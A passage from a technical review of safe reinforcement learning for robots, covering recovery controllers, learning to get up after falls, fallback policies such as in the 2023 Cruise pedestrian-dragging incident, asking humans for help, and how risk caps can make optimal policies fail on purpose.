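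Suppose a robot patrols a corridor indefinitely. At each step in the middle, it stays there with probability 0.9 and drifts to the area beside the stairs with probability 0.1. Beside the stairs, it returns to the middle with probability 0.5, stays with probability 0.3 and falls with probability 0.2. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is 7.6% if it starts in the middle and 5.6% if it starts beside the stairs. Over 1,000 steps, both chances are below one in 100 billion, but the chance from beside the stairs is still 0.74 times the chance from the middle.

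This ratio settles down because survival over many steps follows a simple pattern. The probability of surviving $t$ steps from state $x$ is approximately

$$Z_t(x) \approx b\,\phi(x)\,\kappa^t,$$

where $b$ is a constant. The number $\kappa$ describes the policy as a whole and is about 0.974 in the corridor, so the chance of having survived shrinks by about 2.6% with each step. The function $\phi$ ranks the states, with a value of 1 in the middle of the corridor and 0.74 beside the stairs. In mathematical terms, $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue of the operator that takes survival probabilities one step further, and $\phi$ is its eigenfunction.

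One can find both by starting with any positive scores and repeatedly replacing each state's score with the average score one step later, counting failure as zero. Each round ends by rescaling the scores so that the highest is 1. The highest score before rescaling converges to $\kappa$, and the rescaled scores converge to $\phi$. Jang and colleagues train a network to do the same from recorded steps, and extend the score to state-action pairs so that it can guide the agent's choices. The theory assumes that the agent has some chance of getting from any safe state to any other before it fails, which excludes strict dead ends.

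They tested the method on four simulated tasks, such as running without dropping a ball from a plate on the robot's back. It balanced reward and time before failure better than ordinary training and two recent safe learning methods did. They also used it to filter the actions of a real robot arm that had learned from demonstrations to pour a bowl of almonds into a pan. The critic learned from 150 successful attempts and 203 that ended in a spill or a collision. Its score dropped when the arm gripped the bowl badly, well before any almonds fell out. Over 20 trials per setting, the filtered arm was safer than one that had learned only from the successful attempts.

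### When a recovery controller acts during training

Recovery RL can record the task policy's proposed action for a rescued step because its off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that a different policy chose. Many walking robots learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, which assumes that the policy it is updating chose every action in the data. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption fails when a recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a designated safe region.

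Suppose the robot is tilting, and its policy would step forward with probability 0.9 and back with probability 0.1. In this state the controller overrides the policy and always steps back. Changing these probabilities cannot affect the outcome, so the correct update is zero. But PPO computes its update as if the policy had chosen to step back. If the episode then earns 5 more units of reward than expected, the update raises the log-odds of stepping back in proportion to $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. If it earns less than expected, the update makes stepping back less likely, even if that was the right action. Because the policy uses one network for all states, these mistaken updates also change the robot's behaviour inside the safe region.

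The usual correction multiplies each update by the probability of the action under the policy, divided by its probability under the controller. But many recovery controllers always choose the same action in the same state. With continuous actions, such a controller has no probability density, so the ratio is undefined. Daneshmand and colleagues simply leave the controller's steps out of the sum. With $\mathcal{R}$ for the safe region and $r(\tau)$ for the return of the whole episode, they prove that

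$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_t \mathbf{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\, r(\tau)\right],$$

where $J^{\text{mix}}$ is the expected return when the policy and the controller share the work. The formula is correct because the controller's choices don't depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$, so they disappear from the derivative. The return still includes everything that happens during a rescue, and the policy can learn that leaving the safe region has bad consequences.

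SafeExplorer also replaces the learned value estimates during a rescue with the rescue's actual result. It trains the policy to imitate the controller, but only on rescues that succeeded. It starts with a small safe region that grows during training, so the controller gradually intervenes less.

Daneshmand and colleagues trained three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and a model of the four-legged Unitree Go1), with ten runs per method. The average number of falls per training run was as follows.

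| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Constrained policy optimization (CPO) | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

SafeExplorer also earned the highest reward of these methods on Ant and Go1, and more than the two constrained methods on HalfCheetah. The constrained methods were supposed to limit falls to 0.05 per episode, but CPO had 0.96 on Go1. The result for Recovery RL is hard to interpret because Daneshmand and colleagues did not run the original version, which uses a different learning algorithm.

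The table leaves out falls that happened while the recovery controllers were being trained. When Daneshmand and colleagues included them, the reduction in falls compared with PPO shrank from 255-fold to 21-fold on HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 2-fold on Ant, and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on Go1. On Ant this implies roughly 18,000 falls to train the controller and 866 to train the policy. CPO, which needs no controller, had 838 falls in total on Ant, though it earned less than half the reward. A designer who can train the controller in a simulator, or reuse it for many tasks, may not mind the extra falls.

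The variant that only corrected the bias earned the lowest reward of any variant on HalfCheetah. A version with the biased update earned at least as much reward as the full system on HalfCheetah and Go1, but it fell 11 times as often on HalfCheetah and 3.4 times as often on Go1. The results are better evidence for the full system than for the correction alone.

### Critics are least accurate where failures are rare

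An agent that successfully avoids danger collects little data about it. Its critic must therefore estimate the risk of unfamiliar actions near failure from few examples, and an error there can be fatal. Bharadhwaj and colleagues still observed quite a few failures when they set the acceptable failure rate to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Failures dropped below the chosen limits only after about 500 episodes. On the surgical robot in the Recovery RL experiments, the recovery policy was not active during any of the violations, so the critic had failed to detect the danger each time.

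Choosing the action with the best safety score can make the problem worse, because the score may be high only by mistake. The arm pouring almonds chose from 50 candidate actions at each step, and it did best when it took the one with the tenth-highest score. Choosing higher-scoring actions generally made its behaviour safer, except when it chose the highest-scoring one. Jang and colleagues explain that the top-scoring action was more likely to be unlike anything in the data. They also warn that their critic may overestimate safety while the policy is still changing.

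Designers can deliberately make an agent overestimate risk or give it records of past failures, but neither method removes the problem. Overestimation makes the agent too cautious, and the records cover only the kinds of failure that someone has already seen. Zhang and colleagues added random actions to their data because a trained agent's failures were too similar to one another.

### A recovery policy can make things worse

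Turning back is sometimes unsafe. A robot that backs away from the stairs may roll into someone behind it, and a car that swerves around one obstacle may no longer be able to avoid the next. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the recovery policy was in control at the time of 83% to 86% of violations in the maze and 95% to 98% in the simpler block-lifting task. The critic had detected the danger, but either too late or without giving the recovery policy enough information to escape. The researchers suggest that the system could call a human supervisor at such moments instead.

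Zhang and colleagues' critic addresses part of this by predicting whether the recovery policy itself would fail. If the policy cannot get out of a certain corner, the critic should mark the corner as dangerous, even though a better policy could escape. The critic's accuracy still depends on the data, and random disturbances can cause a good recovery policy to fail.

A poor recovery controller may be worse than none. On Ant, 8.7% of rescues in SafeExplorer ended in a fall, and the system still learned well because it imitated only successful rescues. Without that filter, at most 2 of 10 runs reached the target reward. But when Daneshmand and colleagues tried even weaker controllers on a two-legged robot, the robot fell about three times as often as with plain PPO and did not learn the task. They recommend measuring how often a controller succeeds before using it in training.

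### A policy that is always rescued may not learn caution

If the robot is always caught at the top of the stairs, its task policy may not learn to avoid them, and the robot may then fall when the rescue is late or never comes. Zhang and colleagues reply that the agent earns less reward during a rescue, because the recovery policy ignores the task, so the agent learns to avoid being interrupted. This works only if the detour loses more reward than the risky shortcut gains. If the delivery robot saved 15 steps by using the stairs and lost 4 whenever it had to turn back, it would keep going there.

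Daneshmand and colleagues tested this by switching off the recovery controller after training. On Ant, the SafeExplorer policy then fell 90 times in the evaluation, compared with 939 for the PPO policy and 460 for the next best variant of their own system, and it kept most of its ability to walk. On Go1, it earned less reward without the controller than with it. The controller was still active on about 5% of Go1 steps at the end of training, and Daneshmand and colleagues intend it to remain in place permanently.

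Relying on a recovery policy is reasonable for a robot that will always have one, but it makes the safety of the main policy hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues added their recovery policy to a four-legged robot that had learned without regard for safety. The share of episodes with violations fell from 91% to 0.2%, and the robot kept about three quarters of its reward, but the recovery policy chose the action on 78% of steps.

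## The view that agents must also act well after failing

Even an agent that tries to turn back will sometimes fail. With the recovery plan from the previous section, the delivery robot still falls on 2% of its deliveries, or once every two or three days at 20 deliveries a day. A simulator would reset after the fall, but in a real building the robot lies at the foot of the stairs with its motors running. Its policy keeps choosing actions, although it has no training data from that position. Advocates of post-failure recovery want designers to train the agent for what comes next, or at least to decide in advance what it should do.

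*Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots, in which robots fell in 26 of 46 trials and people had to step in after 25 of those falls.

What an agent can usefully do depends on the failure. A robot that has fallen on a flat floor may be able to get up and carry on, which undoes the failure. A car that has hit a pedestrian can't undo the collision, but it can avoid making the injuries worse. A robot arm that has knocked its only tool off the table needs someone to pick it up, so it needs to recognise that it is stuck and call for help.

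### Learning to stand up

Engineers usually treat standing up as a separate learning problem, in which episodes start from a fallen pose instead of ending there. In *ASE* (2022), a project on simulated characters, 10% of training episodes began in a random fallen pose, which the researchers produced by dropping the character from the air. For *Stand, Walk, Navigate* (2025), researchers dropped a simulated four-legged robot with wheels from heights of one to two metres to collect 100,000 starting poses. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) describes early tests of a learned recovery policy on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal, from positions that included lying almost upside down.

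These training setups can still have terminal states. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025), every episode starts with the robot on the ground but ends early if the torso pitches beyond 135° or the robot moves too violently. The agent learns what to do after a fall, but not after either of those events.

A reward for standing up is harder to write than one for walking. When a robot walks, its forward progress can be measured within a few dozen simulation steps. But a robot on its back may have to lower its torso for several seconds before raising it, so a reward for height alone discourages the right movement. He et al. addressed this by training the Unitree G1, a medium-sized humanoid, in two stages.

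In the first stage, the simulated robot earned reward for raising its head, becoming upright and putting weight on its feet, with almost no limits on speed or force. It learned to stand up in less than a second, which would have been unsafe on a real machine. The researchers then slowed this motion to eight seconds and trained a second policy to follow it. The second policy had to move smoothly, start from thousands of different poses, and cope with varied ground and physical properties. When they combined all these requirements in a single stage, the robot did not learn to stand up.

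The second stage prepares the policy for differences between the simulator and the real world, but success in simulation is weak evidence that this preparation has worked. One version of the policy, trained with a simplified model of the robot's body, stood up in 94% of simulated tests with the full model but failed all five trials on a real flat floor. An earlier method from computer animation succeeded in 93% of simulated tests, but its movements were so jerky that He and colleagues considered it unsafe for the real robot.

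They tested their policies on a real G1 on six surfaces, from concrete to a snow field. The robot got up from its back in 78.3% of attempts, compared with 41.7% for the manufacturer's controller. It rolled from its front to its back in 98.3% of attempts. A robot that lands on its front has to roll over and then get up, so if the two steps succeed independently, it would get up about 77% of the time. On slopes and snow, the robot sometimes rose partway and fell again.

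*HiFAR* (2025) reports 40 successes in 40 attempts on a real humanoid, 20 from the back and 20 from the front, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. Success rates depend heavily on where the robot falls. In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to get up from underneath obstacles such as tables, where trying to stand too early can trap it further. They rewarded the robot for each reduction in its overlap with the obstacle, without prescribing a way out. It succeeded in 95 of 150 attempts (63%) across seven real scenes. In one scene, it stood up by tipping a rigid equipment case aside, which would not be acceptable with every obstacle.

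Standing up is of little use if the robot immediately falls again. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniReLo*, therefore define recovery as reaching a position from which the robot can carry out its next command. They compute a progress score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 from the robot's height and posture, the position of its weight over its feet, the bend of its knees, and any slipping or sliding downhill. The task reward is then

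$$R^{\text{task}} = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{rise}} + \alpha\,R^{\text{command}},$$

so the robot works mainly on rising at first and gradually shifts to walking as instructed. Xu and colleagues also choose the starting poses carefully. They prefer poses whose chance of recovery varies most between types of ground, because the robot learns little from poses that are easy everywhere or hopeless everywhere.

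A single policy for walking and getting up can get up almost as reliably as a specialist. In simulation, the combined policy in *ReLoco* (2026) got up from 98.3% of random fallen poses, compared with 99.9% for HoST, a policy trained only to stand up. A controller that followed one fixed get-up motion got up from 49.7%. Training was also faster with an assisting force of 400 newtons that faded to zero. With this force, the robot was getting up unaided after about 1,900 rounds of training. Without it, the success rate took about 16,900 rounds to pass 80%.

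### Falling with less damage

A robot that can no longer regain its balance is in a dead end until it hits the ground, so its designers have to reward it for something other than avoiding the fall, such as landing softly.

In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system for the G1 that intervenes only once a fall is unavoidable. A small neural network monitors the robot's joints and orientation for signs of a fall. To train it, they made a simulated robot fall 81,920 times with pushes, slips, trips, sensor noise and delays. Because the exact moment a stumble becomes a fall is hard to identify, they labelled the first two thirds of each recording as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling, and left out the part in between. In one configuration, the network gave an average of 0.41 seconds' warning and raised false alarms in 0.06% of stable states.

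When the alarm goes off, a second policy takes over. Its reward penalises impact forces on the robot's body, with a weight of 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. The penalty also adjusts for how heavy each part is. The robot learned to pull in its legs so that its lower body landed first, to brace with its elbows, and to turn its wrists to keep its hands off the ground.

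In simulation, the average peak contact force was 1,279 newtons, 68% less than when the walking controller kept running during the fall. That comparison is weak because few engineers would leave the controller running. Compared with letting the joints go soft, a common alternative, the reduction was 59%. The robot's head or hands hit something in 0.7% of falls, compared with 56% with soft joints. On the real robot, Meng and colleagues measured a peak impulse 22% lower than with soft joints. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it would not help the delivery robot on the stairs.

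Researchers disagree about which parts to protect. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that people can sacrifice an arm to save their head because arms heal, whereas a commercial robot with any broken part has to stop working until it is repaired. Changing the robot's body can also help. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines soft protectors with a policy that learned from demonstrations to land on them. The robot fell repeatedly without structural damage. Ordinary reinforcement learning without demonstrations often failed to find a stable solution.

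In *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators* (2023), a four-legged robot learned to use its arm to cushion a fall and then push itself up. Over 2,560 simulated episodes per policy, it recovered 98.9% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a policy that kept the arm folded.

### Returning to safety after a violation

Some failures last until the agent corrects them. A robot that has entered a forbidden area, for instance, is in violation for as long as it stays there. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called RESPO that gives the agent an objective in this situation. A state is feasible if some policy can avoid all violations from there on. The set of feasible states is again the viability kernel, but here a violation does not end the episode, so the agent may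 be able to return to a feasible state.

In a feasible state, a RESPO agent maximises reward subject to committing no violations. In any other state it ignores the reward and tries to keep its total future violations as small as possible. If outcomes are not random, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,V^\pi(s)\,(1-\phi^*(s)) \;-\; V_c^\pi(s)\,\phi^*(s)\,\right],$$

with the condition that $V_c^\pi(s) = 0$ in every feasible starting state. Here $V^\pi$ is the expected return, $V_c^\pi$ is the discounted sum of violation costs, and $\phi^*$ is 0 in feasible states and 1 elsewhere. When outcomes are random, $\phi^*$ becomes the probability that even the safest policy will commit a violation, and the agent balances the two aims accordingly.

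Ganai and colleagues designed this objective to fix a problem in an earlier method, reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL). Outside the feasible region, an RCRL agent minimises its single worst future violation. They point out that the agent may then keep violating the constraint indefinitely, even if it could return to safety.

Suppose a robot is in a forbidden area where every step is a violation of size 1, and the only way out crosses a more dangerous spot where the violation is 5. An RCRL agent stays for ever, because its worst violation is then 1 rather than 5. A RESPO agent adds up the discounted violations instead. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ if it stays and $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$ if it leaves, so it leaves.

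The RESPO agent leaves only if the discount factor is high enough. At 0.7, the discounted cost is only 3.3 for staying and 4.5 for leaving, so the agent would stay too. Ganai and colleagues prove that the best policy under their objective will return to the feasible region if outcomes are not random, a way back exists, and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

The guarantee is weaker with neural networks, because training may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. Ganai and colleagues report that their method combines reward and safety better than earlier methods on a range of simulated tasks, with few or no violations. But a low number of violations doesn't show how well an agent recovers, since it could also come from avoiding violations.

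Agents built on language models can also get stuck after a mistake. *PivotOPD* (2026) describes tests in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, where one agent picked up a tomato instead of an egg. The original model put the tomato in the microwave and never found the egg. After training on how to recover from such mistakes, the model put the tomato aside, fetched the egg and finished the task. Across 72 such mistakes, the trained model recovered about nine times as often as the original. Untrained agents rarely try the action that would correct the mistake, so they learn little from ordinary trial and error.

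### Fallback policies and the minimal risk condition

When a failure can't be undone, the next best thing is to keep it from getting worse. Designers often leave this to a fallback policy, a simple controller that takes over when the main one can no longer be trusted. In automated driving, the fallback's goal is a "minimal risk condition", which usually means that the car has stopped somewhere out of the way. Koopman (2024) explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term only means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, which does not have to be the option with the least risk.

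A driverless car may have several fallbacks, and the one it uses depends on what still works. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, sorted malfunctions into five levels. At the third level, the car could still pull over to a safe place at the side of the road. At the fourth, it slowed down gradually while steering away from dangerous places such as intersections. At the fifth, after a total loss of its main driving functions, it stopped quickly in its own lane. After a collision, the software also chose whether to pull over or stay put, based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

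This choice went badly wrong on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Cruise (2024) later filed an investigation report with the California Public Utilities Commission that included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

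Exponent found that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision. The software inferred the point of impact from the object's last tracked position. The pedestrian was so low and close to the car that its laser sensors detected only her raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a side collision, it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software did not classify its position as a suitable place to stop.

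The car stopped dragging her because its software also misdiagnosed what happened next. Her body was holding back one of the wheels, which caused conflicting wheel sensor readings, and the software treated this as a malfunction. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as part of a person.

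Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the car would have remained stationary with an update. It estimated that the faulty response could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Koopman argues that the car should have needed a remote operator's permission before moving again. Operators connected to it within five seconds, but it was already pulling over.

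The car is not known to have used a reinforcement learning policy. Exponent's analysis describes a deep-learning model that predicted the movements of other road users, but Cruise redacted most of the description of how the car planned its own movements. The case is relevant because the software misidentified the situation and then correctly carried out the fallback designed for the one it had identified. Training an agent on simulated collisions would not prevent this error unless the simulator also reproduced what the sensors miss after a collision.

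A car sometimes needs to move after a collision, because staying put can be dangerous on a fast road or a railway crossing. At low speed on a city street, however, moving needlessly is the worse mistake, because it can crush someone, while stopping needlessly blocks a lane for a few minutes. When the software can't account for an object the car has just hit, this difference favours staying still until a person has looked.

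### Asking for a reset

Robots that learn in the real world need someone to put things back after each attempt. Leave No Trace, a method that Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead trains a reset policy to return to the starting position while the main policy learns the task. As Daneshmand and colleagues describe it, the reset policy takes over early if its value estimate indicates that the agent is about to reach a state it could not return from. If the reset policy fails to return, the agent asks a person for help.

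A failed return does not always mean the agent is stuck, because the reset policy may not have learned the way back yet. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) therefore train the agent to recognise irreversible states, from which no policy can get back without outside help. Their method, PAINT, learns to identify these states from a person's answers to questions about states the agent has visited.

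PAINT needs few questions because once the agent is in an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, until someone intervenes. The person only needs to find the moment when the agent got stuck. The first question is about the middle of the recording. If the agent could still get back at that point, it got stuck later or not at all, so the next question is about the middle of the second half. Otherwise, the next question is about the middle of the first half. A recording of $T$ steps needs about $\log_2 T$ questions, or roughly 9 for 500 steps.

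In a simulated maze with trenches, PAINT needed answers about 3,260 states to label all 200,000 that the agent visited, or about eight questions per 500-step episode. Earlier safe learning methods, including those of Thomas and colleagues and of Srinivasan and colleagues, needed a label for every state.

PAINT uses the labels to train a classifier, and the agent asks for help when the classifier gives it less than a 50% chance of getting back. The agent also receives a penalty of $(R_{\min}-\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ for entering an irreversible state, which is slightly worse than receiving the lowest possible reward forever. After asking for help, the agent may move at random for a while before the person arrives. In the maze, this random movement made learning more efficient because the agent collected more varied examples of being stuck.

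Xie and colleagues compared PAINT with Leave No Trace and other methods on simulated tasks. PAINT needed 80 resets to learn to move a mug around a table and 124 to learn to insert a peg into a hole, roughly one for every 25,000 steps. They say that earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. MEDAL used only 10 resets because it had no way to request more, but it made little progress. A simulated cheetah that had to run at changing speeds needed about 750.

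The cheetah counted as irreversibly stuck whenever it was on its back. Other researchers have trained legged robots to get up from similar positions, so this agent needed help partly because it had not learned to do the same. Training it to roll over could have avoided many of the 750 resets. Training would not help in other cases, such as when a peg is out of a robot arm's reach.

The classifier can also be wrong. If the agent meets a new way of getting stuck late in training, the classifier may not detect it, and the agent could wait a long time before asking for help. In the maze, the classifier made the opposite mistake and labelled everything off the route to the goal as irreversible. This helped the agent focus on the task, but on a real robot it could lead to unnecessary calls for help. Xie and colleagues did not test PAINT on real robots.

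### Asking before an irreversible mistake

If a mistake would destroy a robot or kill someone, asking for help afterwards is too late. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. The agent acts on its own if its situation is similar to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks. It never receives any rewards in this part of the theory. It also can't observe the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one has happened.

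The aim is for the agent to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor would. This standard is stricter than in most learning theory, where an agent may keep making mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough. An agent that made one mistake in its first 100 steps and ten in its first 10,000 would count as learning well. But if each mistake could be fatal, the agent would not survive to benefit from what it learned. The theory therefore requires the agent's total additional risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the run gets longer.

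An agent could meet this standard by asking the mentor at every step, so a method is useful only if the agent also asks rarely. The approach requires a competent mentor who answers in time and an agent that can tell which situations are similar. The Cruise car would have failed the second requirement, because its software mistook a person in front of the car for an object at its side.

### Whether recovery makes failure more common

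Critics can object that post-failure recovery reduces an agent's loss from failing, and so leads it to fail more often. The delivery robot shows how this could happen. Suppose its designer sets a penalty of 135 for falling down the stairs. The short route is then worth $13.2 - 13.5 = -0.3$, so the robot takes the long route, which is worth 0, and never falls.

Now suppose the designer trains it to get up after a fall and finish the delivery in another 10 steps. A fall is then worth $20 - 13 = 7$ before the penalty, instead of $-3$, and the short route is worth

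$$0.9 \times 15 + 0.1 \times 7 - 13.5 = 0.7.$$

The robot switches to the short route and falls on 10% of its deliveries. It handles falls better than before, but anyone on the stairs is in more danger.

The designer can prevent this by raising the penalty for a fall by 10, the amount that the ability to recover adds to the fall's value. A cap on the probability of falling would also work without adjustment, because a fall counts towards the cap whether or not the robot gets up. The designer can also train walking and getting up separately. If the walking policy's training episodes still end at a fall, its value estimates leave out any reward a getting-up policy might earn later. He and colleagues train getting up as a separate task, and SafeFall leaves the walking controller unchanged. Combined policies such as those in *ReLoco* and *UniReLo* are more exposed to the problem, because the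 same agent collects reward before and after the fall.

No published study appears to have measured whether learning to get up makes a robot fall more often. The closest evidence comes from simulations by Daneshmand and colleagues, in which robots with a ready-made recovery controller fell far less often during training than robots without one. But the controller only tried to prevent falls, and each fall ended the episode, so the robots never practised getting up. A direct test would train the same robot with and without practice at getting up, push both versions equally hard and count the falls.

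Training on falls can also affect how a robot reacts to a stumble. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) warns that a robot trained only on complete falls would treat any minor loss of balance as a fall. The method therefore combines parts of recorded movements so that the robot can also recover its balance without going down. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) counts how often robots fall again after getting up, but this count does not show whether the training caused the first fall.

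A protective system can cause a fall if it raises a false alarm. SafeFall has a false alarm rate of 0.06% and checks for a fall 50 times a second, so if false alarms were spread evenly over time, there would be one about every 33 seconds. The rate in normal walking is probably much lower, since the test recordings were of robots that were already losing their balance, and Meng and colleagues saw no false alarms when they pushed the real robot. Even so, a false alarm every few hours would be hazardous, because the robot would deliberately drop to the ground each time.

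People may also take more risks when failure does less damage. Meng and colleagues present this as a benefit, because researchers can try more aggressive ways of controlling a robot without fear of breaking it. The robot may still suffer less damage overall. SafeFall reduced the peak contact force by 59% compared with soft joints, so if damage were proportional to that force, falls would have to become about 2.5 times as common to cancel out the reduction. Neither this calculation nor SafeFall's reward accounts for people the robot might land on.

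## Do risk caps make agents fail on purpose or ignore safety after a failure?

A cap limits how often an agent may fail, but not in which runs or why. Several groups of researchers, including some who design algorithms for capped problems, have found that this can lead to strange behaviour. The best policy under a cap may exceed the limit in some runs because it stays well below it in others. It may give up on a task because failing scores better than trying. If a run continues after a failure, the agent may have no reason to avoid a second one. "Failing on purpose" here means choosing an action that will probably lead to failure when a safer one is available.

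### Breaking the limit in some runs

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the first problem with a rover that must cross a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward than tunnel B but may contain rocks, and driving over them damages the wheels, at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The designer caps the expected cost at 5.

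The rover can't see directly whether tunnel A is rocky. At first it considers rocks as likely as not, and then it gets a reading from a sensor that is right 80% of the time. Half of the time the sensor indicates rocks, which raises their probability to 80% and the expected cost of entering tunnel A to 8. The rest of the time it indicates a clear tunnel, and the expected cost falls to 2. A rover that enters tunnel A whatever the sensor indicates has an expected cost of

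$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5,$$

so it meets the limit exactly. Since tunnel A also offers more reward, this is the best policy. In half of all runs, then, the rover enters a tunnel that is probably rocky, at an expected cost of 8, although it could have taken tunnel B. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

The limit permits this because it applies only to the average cost at the start, so the low cost after a clear reading offsets the high cost after a rocky one. Lowering the limit helps only gradually. With a limit of 4, the rover could still enter tunnel A after three quarters of the rocky readings. It would stop doing so only at a limit of 1, and a designer would have to know the sensor's accuracy and the odds of rocks in advance to calculate that number.

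In an ordinary decision problem, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal at each later step. This isn't true in the cave, because whether the rover should enter a tunnel that looks rocky depends on what it would have done if the tunnel had looked clear. If the rover replans after a rocky reading, with the same limit of 5, it chooses tunnel B.

Replanning can give worse results than following either original plan. Ho and colleagues solved a simplified version of the cave in which always going through tunnel A earns 12 and choosing tunnel B at the start earns 10, each with an expected cost of 5. A rover that headed for tunnel A and replanned on the way earned only 6.12 on average. In one of their larger problems, replanning raised the share of runs that broke the limit from 51% to 78%.

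Ho and colleagues tested six problems in all. CGCP, a planner designed for the standard kind of limit, produced policies that broke the limit in 36% to 75% of runs, meaning that the expected cost already incurred in the run exceeded the whole allowance. They conclude that self-destruction is built into the standard formulation rather than a rare accident. The numbers don't show how common it is in practice, though, because two of the six problems are versions of the cave, which they designed to produce self-destruction.

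A cap on the probability of failure has the same weakness, which is why the delivery robot could meet its 5% cap by tossing a coin to choose between the two routes.

### Giving up because failure is cheap

In the cave, the rover breaks its limit to earn more reward. An agent may also fail because failing has a lower cost than succeeding. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a one-step task. The agent can do nothing, which has a cost of 0 and always fails, or it can try, which has a cost of 1 and succeeds half of the time. The designer requires a success rate of at least 25%.

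An agent that always tries succeeds 50% of the time at an average cost of 1. The lowest-cost policy that meets the requirement tries half of the time, which gives a success rate of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$ and an average cost of 0.5. In half of all runs, the agent fails by doing nothing, and each successful run still has a cost of 1.

Whether an agent will do this depends on a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the implicit value of one success. Trying has a cost of 1 and adds $0.5\lambda$ in expected value, so the two options are equally good at $\lambda = 2$. In general, the agent gives up wherever the extra cost of carrying on exceeds $\lambda$ times the extra chance of success.

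Schmid and colleagues then simulated a robot that had 15 steps to reach a target without entering a forbidden area, while random disturbances pushed it off course. The robot had to minimize the sum of the speeds it chose, a proxy for battery use, with a required success rate of 60%. They ran the best policy 1,000 times in each of four layouts. In successful runs, the sum averaged between 9.21 and 16.38, depending on the layout. In failed runs, it averaged between 0.68 and 0.96, because the robot usually stayed close to where it started.

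When allowed a failure rate of 40%, the robot took careful routes on about 60% of its trips and gave up on most of the others, rather than taking the risky, energy-saving shortcuts a designer might expect. In one layout, Schmid and colleagues found that raising the required success rate reduced the number of robots that stayed near the start but did not change the energy used in a successful run. In a case like this, the designer can prevent most of the deliberate failures by requiring a higher success rate, as long as the extra energy use is acceptable.

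The experiment shows robots abandoning a delivery and staying near the start to save energy, which is a fairly harmless way to fail. It doesn't show robots crashing on purpose. But both count equally as failure in the mathematics, so if crashing used less energy than any other way to fail, the best policy would use it.

The altered delivery problem, in which delivering the parcel is worth $-10$ and jumping down the stairs $-1$, provides an example. Under a 5% cap on falls, the robot's best policy is to jump on 5% of its trips and deliver the parcel on the rest, which is worth

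$$0.95 \times (-10) + 0.05 \times (-1) = -9.55.$$

The negative rewards, not the cap, give the robot an incentive to jump. A large enough penalty would remove that incentive, but the cap leaves it in place and lets the robot act on it until the risk allowance runs out. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, call this kind of behaviour "hedonistic" and suggest that other definitions of safety might prevent it.

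### After the limit is broken

If failure ends the episode, the agent takes no later actions for a risk cap to affect. In *Vulcan*, a paper on planning under a risk cap, Ayton and Williams (2018) assume that any failure ends the mission. They note in a footnote that this assumption isn't strictly necessary, but it lets them avoid discussing how an agent should act if the mission continues after a failure.

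Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, solve the problem for runs that do continue. They add a variable $b$ to the state, which is 1 as long as the run has been safe and drops to 0 for good at the first violation. Let $\ell_k$ be the cost of step $k$, $N$ the last step, and $J_k$ the lowest total the agent can achieve from step $k$ onward. Then

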